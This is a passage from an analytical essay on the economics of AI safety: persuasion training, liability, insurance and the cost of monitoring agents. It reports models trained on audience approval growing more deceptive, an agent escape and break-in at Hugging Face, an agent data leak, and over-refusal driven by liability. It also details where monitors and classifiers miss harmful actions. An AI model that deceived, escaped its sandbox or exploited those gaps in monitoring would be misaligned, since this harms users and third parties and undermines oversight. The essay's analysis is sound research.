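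So users probably stop developers from making flattery much more obvious, but give developers little reason to reduce it. A company that buys a model for its staff has more reason to object, because it wants good decisions and isn't the one being flattered, but it would first have to notice that the advice was biased.

### Training a model to win customers

A deployer can also train a model directly on what its audience rewards. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this affects honesty in two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

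For each item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different personalities, who each commented on both messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the one most of them picked. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Finally, GPT-4o compared the finished messages with the original facts and flagged falsehoods and other harmful content.

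The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that was no more persuasive after training would win 50% of contests against its untrained version.

| Job | Model | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
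| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models.

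The study's best-known figures make the trade-off look neater than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but they come from different training methods. With text feedback, Llama's sales rose by 5.9 percentage points and its rate of deception rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%.

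It is also unclear whether the audience was rewarding the lies. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40% more likely to mislead but won almost no extra customers, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Some of the dishonesty may be a side effect of training models to sound persuasive. El and Zou found that real people did prefer the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

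The simulated shoppers never received the watch case. A real shop that lied would face returns, bad reviews and perhaps a claim for false advertising, which would make lying less profitable. The experiment is therefore closest to markets where the audience never checks the claims, as with posts that people read once and share. In such markets, a deployer that trains on engagement may unintentionally get more falsehoods and lose nothing as a result.

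### Faults that buyers cannot see

Suppose a safer model costs a developer an extra £10 per customer and saves each customer £30 in failures that are hard to detect in advance. Buyers who could verify this would pay up to £30 more, and any premium between £10 and £30 would leave both sides better off. Buyers who can't verify it hear the same promise from careful and careless developers. If they believe half are telling the truth, they will pay at most £15 extra. The careful developer keeps £5 of that after its extra costs, while the careless one keeps all £15.

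Careful developers then have a reason to stop being careful. As some do, buyers become more sceptical and offer less, and once the premium falls below £10, developers lose money on safety. Buyers get the less safe model even though they would have paid for the safer one. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars.

Reputation can solve the problem if buyers learn of failures soon enough and can trace them to the model. It works poorly for rare failures. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations on average, a trial of 2,000 conversations has about an 82% chance of showing nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a buyer would need to check about 30,000 conversations that resemble its real use of the model and find no failures.

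Developers see far more conversations than any single buyer, but they have reasons to keep what they learn private. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the companies held the logs of how people used their models, the reports of safety incidents and the internal measurements, so outsiders found it nearly impossible to check claims about safety. The researchers also classified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five large AI companies and six American universities had published since 2020. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems of models in use, such as persuasion, medical advice or hallucinations. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%, which may reflect their lack of data. Companies may study these problems without publishing the results.

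An outside audit could give buyers some of the missing information, but only if it measured the right thing. The flattering GPT-4o would have passed an audit that repeated OpenAI's own release tests, because none of them measured sycophancy. An audit also has to cover the version the buyer will use. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, so an annual report could have been out of date for most of the year. The auditor would need access to logs from real use. It would also need to have something to lose if it approved a bad model, because otherwise a developer could choose the most lenient auditor.

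A certificate is useful to buyers only if it is harder for careless developers to get than for careful ones. In the example above, buyers would learn nothing from a certificate that cost every developer £5 per customer. To support the full £30 premium, the certificate would have to cost a careless developer more than £30 per customer, or be impossible for it to get. It would also have to cost a careful developer less than £20 per customer, since that developer has already spent £10 on safety.

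With a warranty, the buyer does not need to judge the model. A promise to pay for hidden failures costs a careless developer £30 per customer and a careful one almost nothing, so only the careful one can offer it cheaply. Insurance premiums could also indicate how careful a developer is. But a warranty pays out only if the buyer discovers the failure and can show that the model caused it, and if the developer can afford to pay. For example, a buyer who never traces a leak of customer data to the agent will not claim for it.

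### When choice among flawed models is enough

Buyers might not need any single developer to be trustworthy if they can take advantage of competition between developers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows when this is true. One of its examples is a doctor who can consult several medical models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every company wants patients to recover, other things being equal, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs. No model is well aligned with the doctor, but the companies' biases oppose one another because they are competing for the same sales.

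Let *u* be how good an outcome is for the doctor, and let *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on be how good it is for each company, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The theory requires that some weighted average of the companies' values, plus a constant *c*, stays close to the doctor's:

|*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

The weights are nonnegative and add up to one. The inequality must hold for every action the doctor might take and every condition the patient might have. ε is the largest error in the match.

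In the version closest to ordinary purchasing, each company first fixes how its model will behave. The doctor then evaluates all the models and uses only the best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, where no company could do better by changing only its own model, the doctor's expected result is at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model.

In the simplest case, two companies have exactly opposed biases, so ε is zero. Suppose both models give slanted advice, and honest advice would improve the doctor's results by 0.2, lower company A's sales by 0.3, and raise company B's by the same amount. Counting the better treatment, A would be 0.1 worse off and B would be 0.5 better off. B therefore has a reason to offer an honest model, and the doctor would choose it. The companies' average gain always equals the doctor's gain, so whenever the doctor could do better, at least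 one company wants to provide the better advice.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether the condition is realistic. They created 100 AI judges by rewording one prompt, then looked for the weighted mixture that came closest to a target set of ethical judgements or film ratings. The mixture's error was about 52% lower than the best single judge's for ethics and about 71% lower for films. This test was rather favourable to the theory, since the judges were variations on one attempt to match people's tastes, and such judges' errors tend to cancel out. In another test, which used nine separate language models and real people's answers to opinion polls, mixtures also usually did better than the best single model. In small simulated markets, adding a second provider to a monopoly usually benefited the user substantially.

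Commercial biases may not cancel out so well. If every developer profits when people spend longer with its chatbot, any average of the developers' interests also favours longer use, and none of them shares the interest of a user who doesn't want to spend longer. All the models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison favoured the user's side, which suggests that some biases are common to the whole industry. One developer without the bias would be enough to restore the guarantee, provided users could recognise its model as better.

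The theory assumes that the user knows how each model behaves and correctly works out which will serve her best. A retailer that runs last year's refund requests through five models and compares the results with its policy comes reasonably close. Someone asking for advice about a quarrel does not, and no buyer can compare models on failures too rare to appear in a trial. The theory also assumes that the chosen model stays the same after the user evaluates it. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers train a model once, at great expense, and then release it in a fixed form, but the frequent updates to GPT-4o show that a model can keep changing after release.

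Developers earn fees from their users, so they also want to be chosen, whereas the theory assumes they care only about what the user ends up doing. The fees should help competition where buyers judge quality well, as companies often can when faults are visible, but they should encourage flattery where users judge a conversation by how it felt.

Even if every condition held, the guarantee would cover only the person who chooses the model. A retailer choosing a model to write sales pitches might do best with the one that exaggerates most convincingly, and the retailer's customers would have no say in the choice.

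## How harm to others comes back to the firm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, reports that Hugging Face contained the breach. Hugging Face had to do this work even though it had neither built nor bought the agents. Unless OpenAI reimburses Hugging Face, the cost of the work is an externality, and a developer that expects never to pay such costs has no financial reason to prevent them by building a stronger sandbox.

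OpenAI may still bear some of the cost. Hugging Face could sue it, an insurer could charge it more, and customers or investors could lose confidence in it.

### When a firm bears only part of the loss

In the earlier investment example, with β = 1, a travel agency that bore all of its accident losses spent £2,000 on safety data. If it bears only a quarter of them, because most travellers who get bad advice never claim, it halves its spending to £1,000 and the total remaining loss doubles.

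| Share of the loss the agency bears | Spending on safety | Total remaining loss | Part of that loss the agency pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| 25% | £1,000 | £4,000 | £1,000 |
| 1% | £200 | £20,000 | £200 |

These figures are only illustrative, because the curve is assumed and the true share of AI losses that returns to firms is unknown. If safety data reduced losses faster, with β = 2, a firm bearing a quarter of the loss would leave about 2.5 times as much loss remaining as a firm bearing all of it. With β = 0.5, it would leave about 1.6 times as much.

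An agency that had merely overlooked some of its own losses would spend more once it learned of them. But if the losses fall on other people, the agency may know their full size and still have no reason to act.

Partial liability can prevent most of the losses that full liability would. Raising the agency's share from 1% to 25% prevents £16,000 of losses, while raising it from 25% to 100% prevents only another £2,000. Courts and insurers therefore don't have to charge a firm for every loss to make it much more careful.

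### Contracts

Developers usually write their contracts to leave most of the loss with the customer when something goes wrong. They typically promise nothing about the accuracy of a model's answers and cap the damages they owe, often at roughly what the customer paid over the past year. Suppose a travel agency pays £20,000 a year for a model that gives hundreds of people wrong visa advice, and the agency has to refund them £300,000. Under such a cap, the developer owes the agency at most £20,000. Many contracts also contain an indemnity, in which the customer promises to repay the developer if somebody else sues over the customer's use of the model.

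Terms of service also forbid certain uses, which gives the developer a defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied the allegations and pointed to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of the chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

Moving a loss from developer to deployer does not necessarily reduce safety. In Tsoy's model, the developer's fees adjust and nobody's investment changes. But that result assumes the deployer understands the risk and can pay for it, and a two-person travel agency may be unable to do either. Target's terms pass some losses on to shoppers, who cannot test or improve the shopping agent. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* suggests that companies use indemnities and liability limits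 to shift risk to their AI vendors and customers. Deployers can therefore resist taking on a developer's losses, though a small deployer has little bargaining power against a large developer.

These terms do not bind third parties that have not agreed to them. Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer when OpenAI's test harmed it, so a liability cap written for customers would not limit what it could claim.

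### Lawsuits

Victims will sue only if they learn of the harm, trace it to an AI system, and expect an award large enough to justify the trouble. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's mistake, but few travellers will go to a tribunal over about 800 dollars. For deployers that use AI to make decisions about people, the law is clearest on discrimination. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* describes those liability rules as well established, whereas courts are still working out who is liable for defamation and privacy harms.

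The best-known suits against developers concern much worse harm. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after sexualised conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge ruled that a chatbot app can be a product under liability law, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. The ruling helps victims because the maker of a defective product can be liable even without proof that it was careless. Families also sued Google, which had signed a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI and rehired its founders.

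In January 2026, the two companies agreed in principle to settle several of these suits. Fortune (2026) reported that they had not disclosed the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The secrecy weakens the settlements' effect on other developers, who cannot tell how much similar harm would cost them.

OpenAI faces a larger group of claims, and a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

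Most of those victims were users, but the harder cases involve third parties. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and lawyers for the heirs blame his conversations with ChatGPT. A state suit centres on her death and a federal suit on his. In April 2026, the federal judge refused OpenAI's request to pause the federal suit, but ruled only on whether the two cases overlapped too much, not on liability (Daily Journal, 2026).

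OpenAI is contesting liability to third parties more directly in Florida. Three suits there concern a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University whose accused gunman had used ChatGPT. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that OpenAI asked the court in October to dismiss the suits. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. If courts accept this, developers will still not have to pay for most of the harm that users do to strangers with a chatbot's help.

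Governments can sue over losses that are too small or too scattered for individual victims to pursue. On 14 October 2026, eight American state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits also warn of rogue agents and cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These cases are the closest the courts have come to making a developer pay for poor containment, but they have only begun.

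Counts of AI lawsuits can exaggerate the pressure on companies to monitor their systems. Carrier Management (2026) cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher in which such suits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, but patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of the cases. Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion, for example, concerned its use of pirated books, and better monitoring of its models would not have reduced that payment.

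### Damages larger than the firm

A firm cannot pay more than it owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. Suppose a software company has assets of £50 million, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing £5 billion of damage. The harm averages £50 million a year, but the owners can lose only £50 million in an accident, so their own loss averages £500,000 a year, or 1% of the total. On the curve in the table, they would spend a tenth as much on safety as a company that could pay in full, and the expected loss would be ten times higher. If the possible damage rose to £50 billion, the owners would have no more reason to be careful.

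An indemnity from such a company is worth at most £50 million to the developer that supplied its model. Contracts that pass liability down to small deployers can therefore leave part of it unpaid, unless victims can also sue the developer.

The largest developers can pay far more. Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value above $1 trillion. But that value depends on its share price, which would probably collapse after a disaster, just as victims were filing claims. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers that specialise in AI think the biggest AI companies may be accumulating liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers sell cover, so their estimate may be too high.

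### Investors and reputation

When a company's harm to others becomes public, or investors expect it, the share price can fall, and shareholders lose money, including employees who own stock. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst describes rogue AI as an operational risk that can affect investors through legal liability or tighter regulation. The fall in share price mostly reflects costs like these. If nobody can make a company pay for the harm it does to strangers, investors have little financial reason to value its shares less.

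In its October 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet the offering attracted orders for six times the available shares, according to Bloomberg Law. Investors may have believed the warning and still wanted shares, because a shareholder can lose only the price of the shares and would suffer from a global catastrophe just as much without owning any. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

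Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It also warned that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Investors who want a higher share price may therefore ask for more testing or for less.

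A damaged reputation hurts a firm when customers leave, but third parties have no business to take elsewhere. The firm therefore loses sales only if its buyers care about harm to others or fear they will be next. A company that uses a coding agent might well take the Hugging Face break-in as a warning about its own systems. It is less likely to switch suppliers because the same developer's chatbot gave a stranger bad advice.

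### What insurance does and who sells it

Insurance can give a firm a reason to care about a rare loss before it happens, because the firm pays a premium every year. The effect on safety depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If a travel agency pays the same premium however careful it is, insurance removes its reason to prevent the losses the policy covers. If the insurer takes £1 off the premium for every £1 of expected claims that the agency prevents, the agency has as much reason to be careful as it had without insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* predicts that companies will improve their practices to get lower premiums, and that those practices will become cheaper as they turn into industry standards. Even a well-designed premium reflects only the losses that somebody could make the firm pay for.

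Much of the existing cover is accidental. According to Hindustan Times, the broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers are "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. Insurers have begun to exclude it explicitly. In 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and fiduciaries. Carrier Management reports that this exclusion also applies when a company fails to recognise AI content made by someone else.

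Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damage from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of those requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Bloomberg Law cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed across 49 states by mid-2026. But filing an exclusion only lets an insurer use it, and AIG says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically.

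It is unclear how many policies now contain an AI exclusion. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited, but *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading and that most clients have not checked their policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excludes AI.

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, two start-ups with ties to the Lloyd's of London market, specialise in AI. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody offers that much.

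Insurers often test a model in simulations before setting a price, which works as a kind of audit. Some policies cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain. These conditions give a deployer a reason to keep track of what it runs. But developers change their models often and cannot fully explain them, so a deployer might pay premiums and still not be covered.

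Standard cybersecurity controls may not help either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell risk evidence to insurers, says these controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. An insurer that prices AI coverage by them would reward the wrong precautions.

Insurance can also leave the cost with the victim's insurer instead of the operator. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, Stewarts expects the victim to look first to its own cyber policy, because such policies typically cover unauthorised access by either a person or a program. The operator's own cover is less certain, because its policy for professional errors generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the operator, which is hard to identify when an agent acted on its own. Unless the victim's insurer can recover the money from the operator, careful companies help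 to pay, through their premiums, for the harm a careless operator caused.

Insurers have particular reason to fear one model failing at many clients. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a £1 million claim. It expects to pay £10 million a year on average. If the failures are independent, claims exceed £20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so a modest reserve is enough. If all the clients use the same model and fail together, the average is still £10 million, but claims total £1 billion in one year out of a hundred. Anthropic warned in its filing that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

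### Charging for catastrophes in advance

Ordinary damages come too late for the largest harms. Bloomberg Law remarks that insurance may hardly matter if AI causes harm on a civilisational scale. The same is true of lawsuits. Several proposals therefore try to make companies pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens.

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the cost of running AI agents is falling much faster than the cost of having people check their work. They describe a "Trojan Horse" externality, in which a company that deploys unchecked agents keeps the gains while society bears the hidden risk. They recommend liability rules that make companies pay for rare, extreme losses, so that reckless companies cannot undercut careful ones.

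In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe. Suppose a developer's conduct carries a one-in-ten chance of a £10 million accident and a one-in-100,000 chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe. The developer could never pay for the catastrophe, which has an expected cost to society of £10 million. If the court adds £100 million in damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer's expected payment rises by a tenth of that, or £10 million, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe.

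A court would have to estimate the one-in-100,000 figure, and nobody has the data to do so. An estimate ten times too high or too low would change the punitive damages tenfold. The approach also works only if catastrophes are preceded by smaller incidents with the same cause, an assumption close to Rohin Shah's reason for optimism. Existing law is another obstacle, because the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they do.

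A small developer could not pay £110 million in any case, so Weil also favours compulsory insurance. The developer would have to find an insurer willing to cover a large sum before it could release a dangerous model. This would make more money available to victims and give the insurer a reason to inspect the developer's work. But if the required cover were $10 billion, it would be 200 times Munich Re's limit, and the rule would at present act as a ban. Insurers also cannot pay damages beyond their own capital, so they too would have little reason to worry about the very worst outcomes.

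Some in the industry want the American government to cover losses above what private insurers can bear. That would make large policies easier to sell. But if the government provided this cover for free, taxpayers would bear the loss and developers would have less reason to prevent it. Charging more for riskier models would avoid this problem, but the government would need the risk estimates that courts and insurers lack.

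David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested a more modest use of insurance. If a company reported a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. Executives would then have a strong reason to fix reported problems, though they might also prefer that staff not record them.

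Liability can also make developers too cautious. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, describes two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court protected the publisher because it feared that liability would discourage useful books. FIRE expects developers that face broad liability for chatbot advice to withhold information on subjects such as cleaning chemicals and dental problems. A developer would have to pay for the harm from bad answers but would receive only a small part of the benefit from good ones, so it might refuse questions worth answering. This objection is weaker for liability that covers the actions of AI agents. OpenAI could be held responsible for an agent's break-in at another company and still let ChatGPT answer questions about fixing a leaking roof.

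## What monitoring costs and how AI changes the cost

A company that expects to pay for any harm its AI agents cause has a reason to monitor them, but how much it monitors depends on the cost. If a person had to approve every action, the agents would save little time. Companies can instead use cheap software to check every action and have people review only the few that look worst.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, such as sending an e-mail or changing a database, and ten of those actions are harmful. The company logs every action. A small, cheap model filters the log and flags 10,000 actions, including nine of the ten harmful ones. A stronger model reviews those and passes 100 of them, including eight harmful ones, to human reviewers. At ten minutes each, the 100 cases take about 17 hours a day to review. If a reviewer decides that an action is harmful, the company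 needs a way to stop the agent.

The table adds prices, which are assumptions. Running the agents costs this company 5p an action, or £50,000 a day.

| Stage | Actions examined | Harmful actions among those it keeps | Assumed price | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01p an action | £100 |
| First filter | 1,000,000 | 9 | 0.01p an action | £100 |
| Stronger model | 10,000 | 8 | 2p an action | £200 |
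| People | 100 | 8 | £36 an hour | £600 |

Monitoring costs £1,000 a day, or 2% of the cost of running the agents. Most of that pays for human reviewers, although they check only one action in 10,000. Having people review all million actions each day would take about 167,000 hours and cost £6 million a day.

### What each stage misses

A monitor can only find what the log contains. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities and pulling credit histories. They argue that keeping and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents would be impractically expensive. Other companies also hold some of the data and do not share it.

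Storing monitoring records looks affordable. If each record took up 100 kilobytes, a million records a day would fill about 36.5 terabytes in a year. At an assumed 2p per gigabyte a month, storing that full year of records would cost about £730 a month. Processing the records and protecting the personal data in them would probably cost more.

Companies can save money by logging only a sample of their agents' actions. Network engineers, for example, may record one packet of data in every 1,000. If agents took ten harmful actions a day, sampling at that rate would catch one every 100 days on average, so sampling suits common faults much better than rare ones. Srikumar and Nguyen also suggest logging more where an agent could do more damage, since an agent that checks loan applications needs closer attention than one that summarises meetings. They say companies currently choose what to monitor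 based on their engineering budgets.

Later stages check only what the first filter flags, so it makes sense for that filter to flag too much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured error rates for a system like this. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks commands from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of the user. Actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading a file, skip the classifier. The rest go through a fast check that answers only yes or no. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the action before deciding whether to block it.

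The fast check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With the slower check added, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of harmful ones, a figure based on just 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Miss rates also depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside experiment that varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 harmful actions, or 81%. About 50 of the missed actions never reached the classifier. Another AI model, with some human checking, decided which actions counted as harmful, which makes the 81% figure less certain.

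The example's false-alarm rate is optimistic. Its two models wrongly send 92 harmless actions a day to people for review. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, they would send 4,000, which would take about 670 hours a day to review. But OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents checked tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised only about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or fewer than seven a day, according to IT Brief Australia. Many came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. This shows that people may have little to review, although the number of alerts doesn't measure how much the monitor missed.

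Human reviewers also miss harmful actions. Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands, and they accepted 93% of the requests. 9to5Mac reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the auto mode classifier caught 89%. After 50 requests, the testers caught only about 5%. Anthropic had a product to promote, and reviewers with ten minutes for each case should do better than testers clicking through prompts. But if the reviewers in the example were as inattentive as the testers, they would stop only one of the eight harmful actions that reached them. Srikumar and Nguyen write that cybersecurity analysts similarly face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% experience burnout.

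The last stage works best if the check comes before the action, but then the agent has to wait. If each check took a second, a task with 300 checked actions would take five minutes longer. Anthropic lets routine edits skip the classifier partly to avoid this delay. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and prompts a person for a decision.

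OpenAI's internal monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. This doesn't delay the agent, but it can only limit damage already done. A fleet that takes a million actions a day would take about 21,000 more in half an hour. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before it was caught, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

A company could also rely on a sandbox or on strict limits on what an agent can access. These cost little per action, but someone must adjust them for each new task, and they protect only against failures that someone predicted.

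### When monitoring pays

Let *H* be the number of harmful actions a day, *r* the share that monitoring stops in time, and *L* the loss that the firm itself would bear from each. Let *C* be the cost of the monitoring system and *F* the cost of the harmless actions that it delays or blocks. Monitoring may also save the firm some staff time, worth *M*, because people no longer have to approve each action. It pays when

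*rHL* + *M* > *C* + *F*

In the example, *r* is 0.8, *H* is 10 and *C* is £1,000. If we leave out *M* and *F*, the firm gains from the check when 8*L* is more than £1,000, so each harmful action must cost it more than £125. If the check comes too late to prevent half of the damage, this threshold rises to £250.

These are the firm's own losses. If it bears only a quarter of the damage, an action must cause more than £500 of damage before the firm gains from monitoring.

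Better alignment also weakens the case for monitoring. If the agents took two harmful actions a day instead of ten, the same system would stop 1.6 of them on average, and would break even only if each action it stopped would have cost the firm £625. But a company might respond by giving its better-behaved agents more valuable work, where each mistake costs more.

Even when a monitoring system as a whole saves more money than it costs, one of its stages may not. The stronger model passes 100 actions a day to human reviewers, and eight of them are harmful. The company could simply block all 100. Instead it pays reviewers £600 a day to identify the 92 harmless ones and let them through, which is worthwhile only if wrongly blocking an action costs more than about £6.50. Reviewers aren't needed when an agent can retry a blocked coding task in seconds, but they probably are when the blocked action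 is a payroll run.

The stronger model is easier to justify. Without it, people would have to review all 10,000 flagged actions, at a cost of £60,000 a day. If they made no mistakes, they would stop nine harmful actions instead of eight, at an extra cost of £59,200. Most firms would accept missing the ninth. A firm can therefore run a good monitoring system and knowingly let two harmful actions through every day.

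The saving in staff time, *M*, may matter more to buyers than the losses avoided. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Garner Health, a healthcare technology company that gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, where an engineering manager found managing permissions tedious. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic says that its business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. Companies that choose auto mode may differ from those that don't, so the classifier may not have caused all of that increase. Still, a company that isn't worried about accidents may buy a monitor because it lets staff stop clicking "approve", but this demand gives the developer little reason to build monitors that don't save time.

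### The falling price of AI reviewers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show that the cost of monitoring can fall quickly. They scan conversations with a model and block those in which users seek detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because they detect dangerous content rather than misbehaving agents, they are better evidence of what it costs to monitor agents than of how well such monitoring works.

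The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled ordinary conversations. With that overhead, the two AI stages in the example would cost the company £11,850 a day instead of £300. Monitoring would then break even only if each harmful action cost the company almost £1,600.

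*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic reduced the cost of monitoring. The first change was a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which was harder to get around but cost about 50% more than the old system.

Then they put a smaller model in front of the main classifier to screen all the traffic and pass on about 10% of it. The smaller model cost about a third as much per check. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the total cost by a factor of 5.4. The smaller model accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it checked about ten times as much traffic as the main classifier.

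The last big saving came from replacing the small model with a probe, which reuses calculations the monitored model has already made. The finished system cost one-fortieth as much as the classifier that had been 50% more expensive. That is just under 1% of the cost of running the model, in line with Srikumar and Nguyen's figure of about 1%. At 1%, monitoring would pay for itself if the example company lost only £150 from each harmful action.

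The cheaper system was also more accurate. It flagged 500 of every million ordinary conversations, while the first version had refused 3,800. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it, but none found a method that drew out answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Most deployers could not copy all of this. A company that only buys access to a model usually cannot read its internal activity, so it depends on the developer for the cheapest kind of check. The developer can spread the engineering cost across all its customers, and may even provide the checks for free. In August 2026, Anthropic turned auto mode on by default for individual and team plans and stopped charging those users for the classifier, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Large enterprise customers still had to opt in.

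### Whether doing gets cheaper faster than checking

Falling prices for AI reviewers do not help much if the work that needs checking grows even faster, as Catalini and colleagues expect. In their model, every task has a cost of automation, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a cost of verification, which depends on scarce human experts:

*c* = *wt*/*S*

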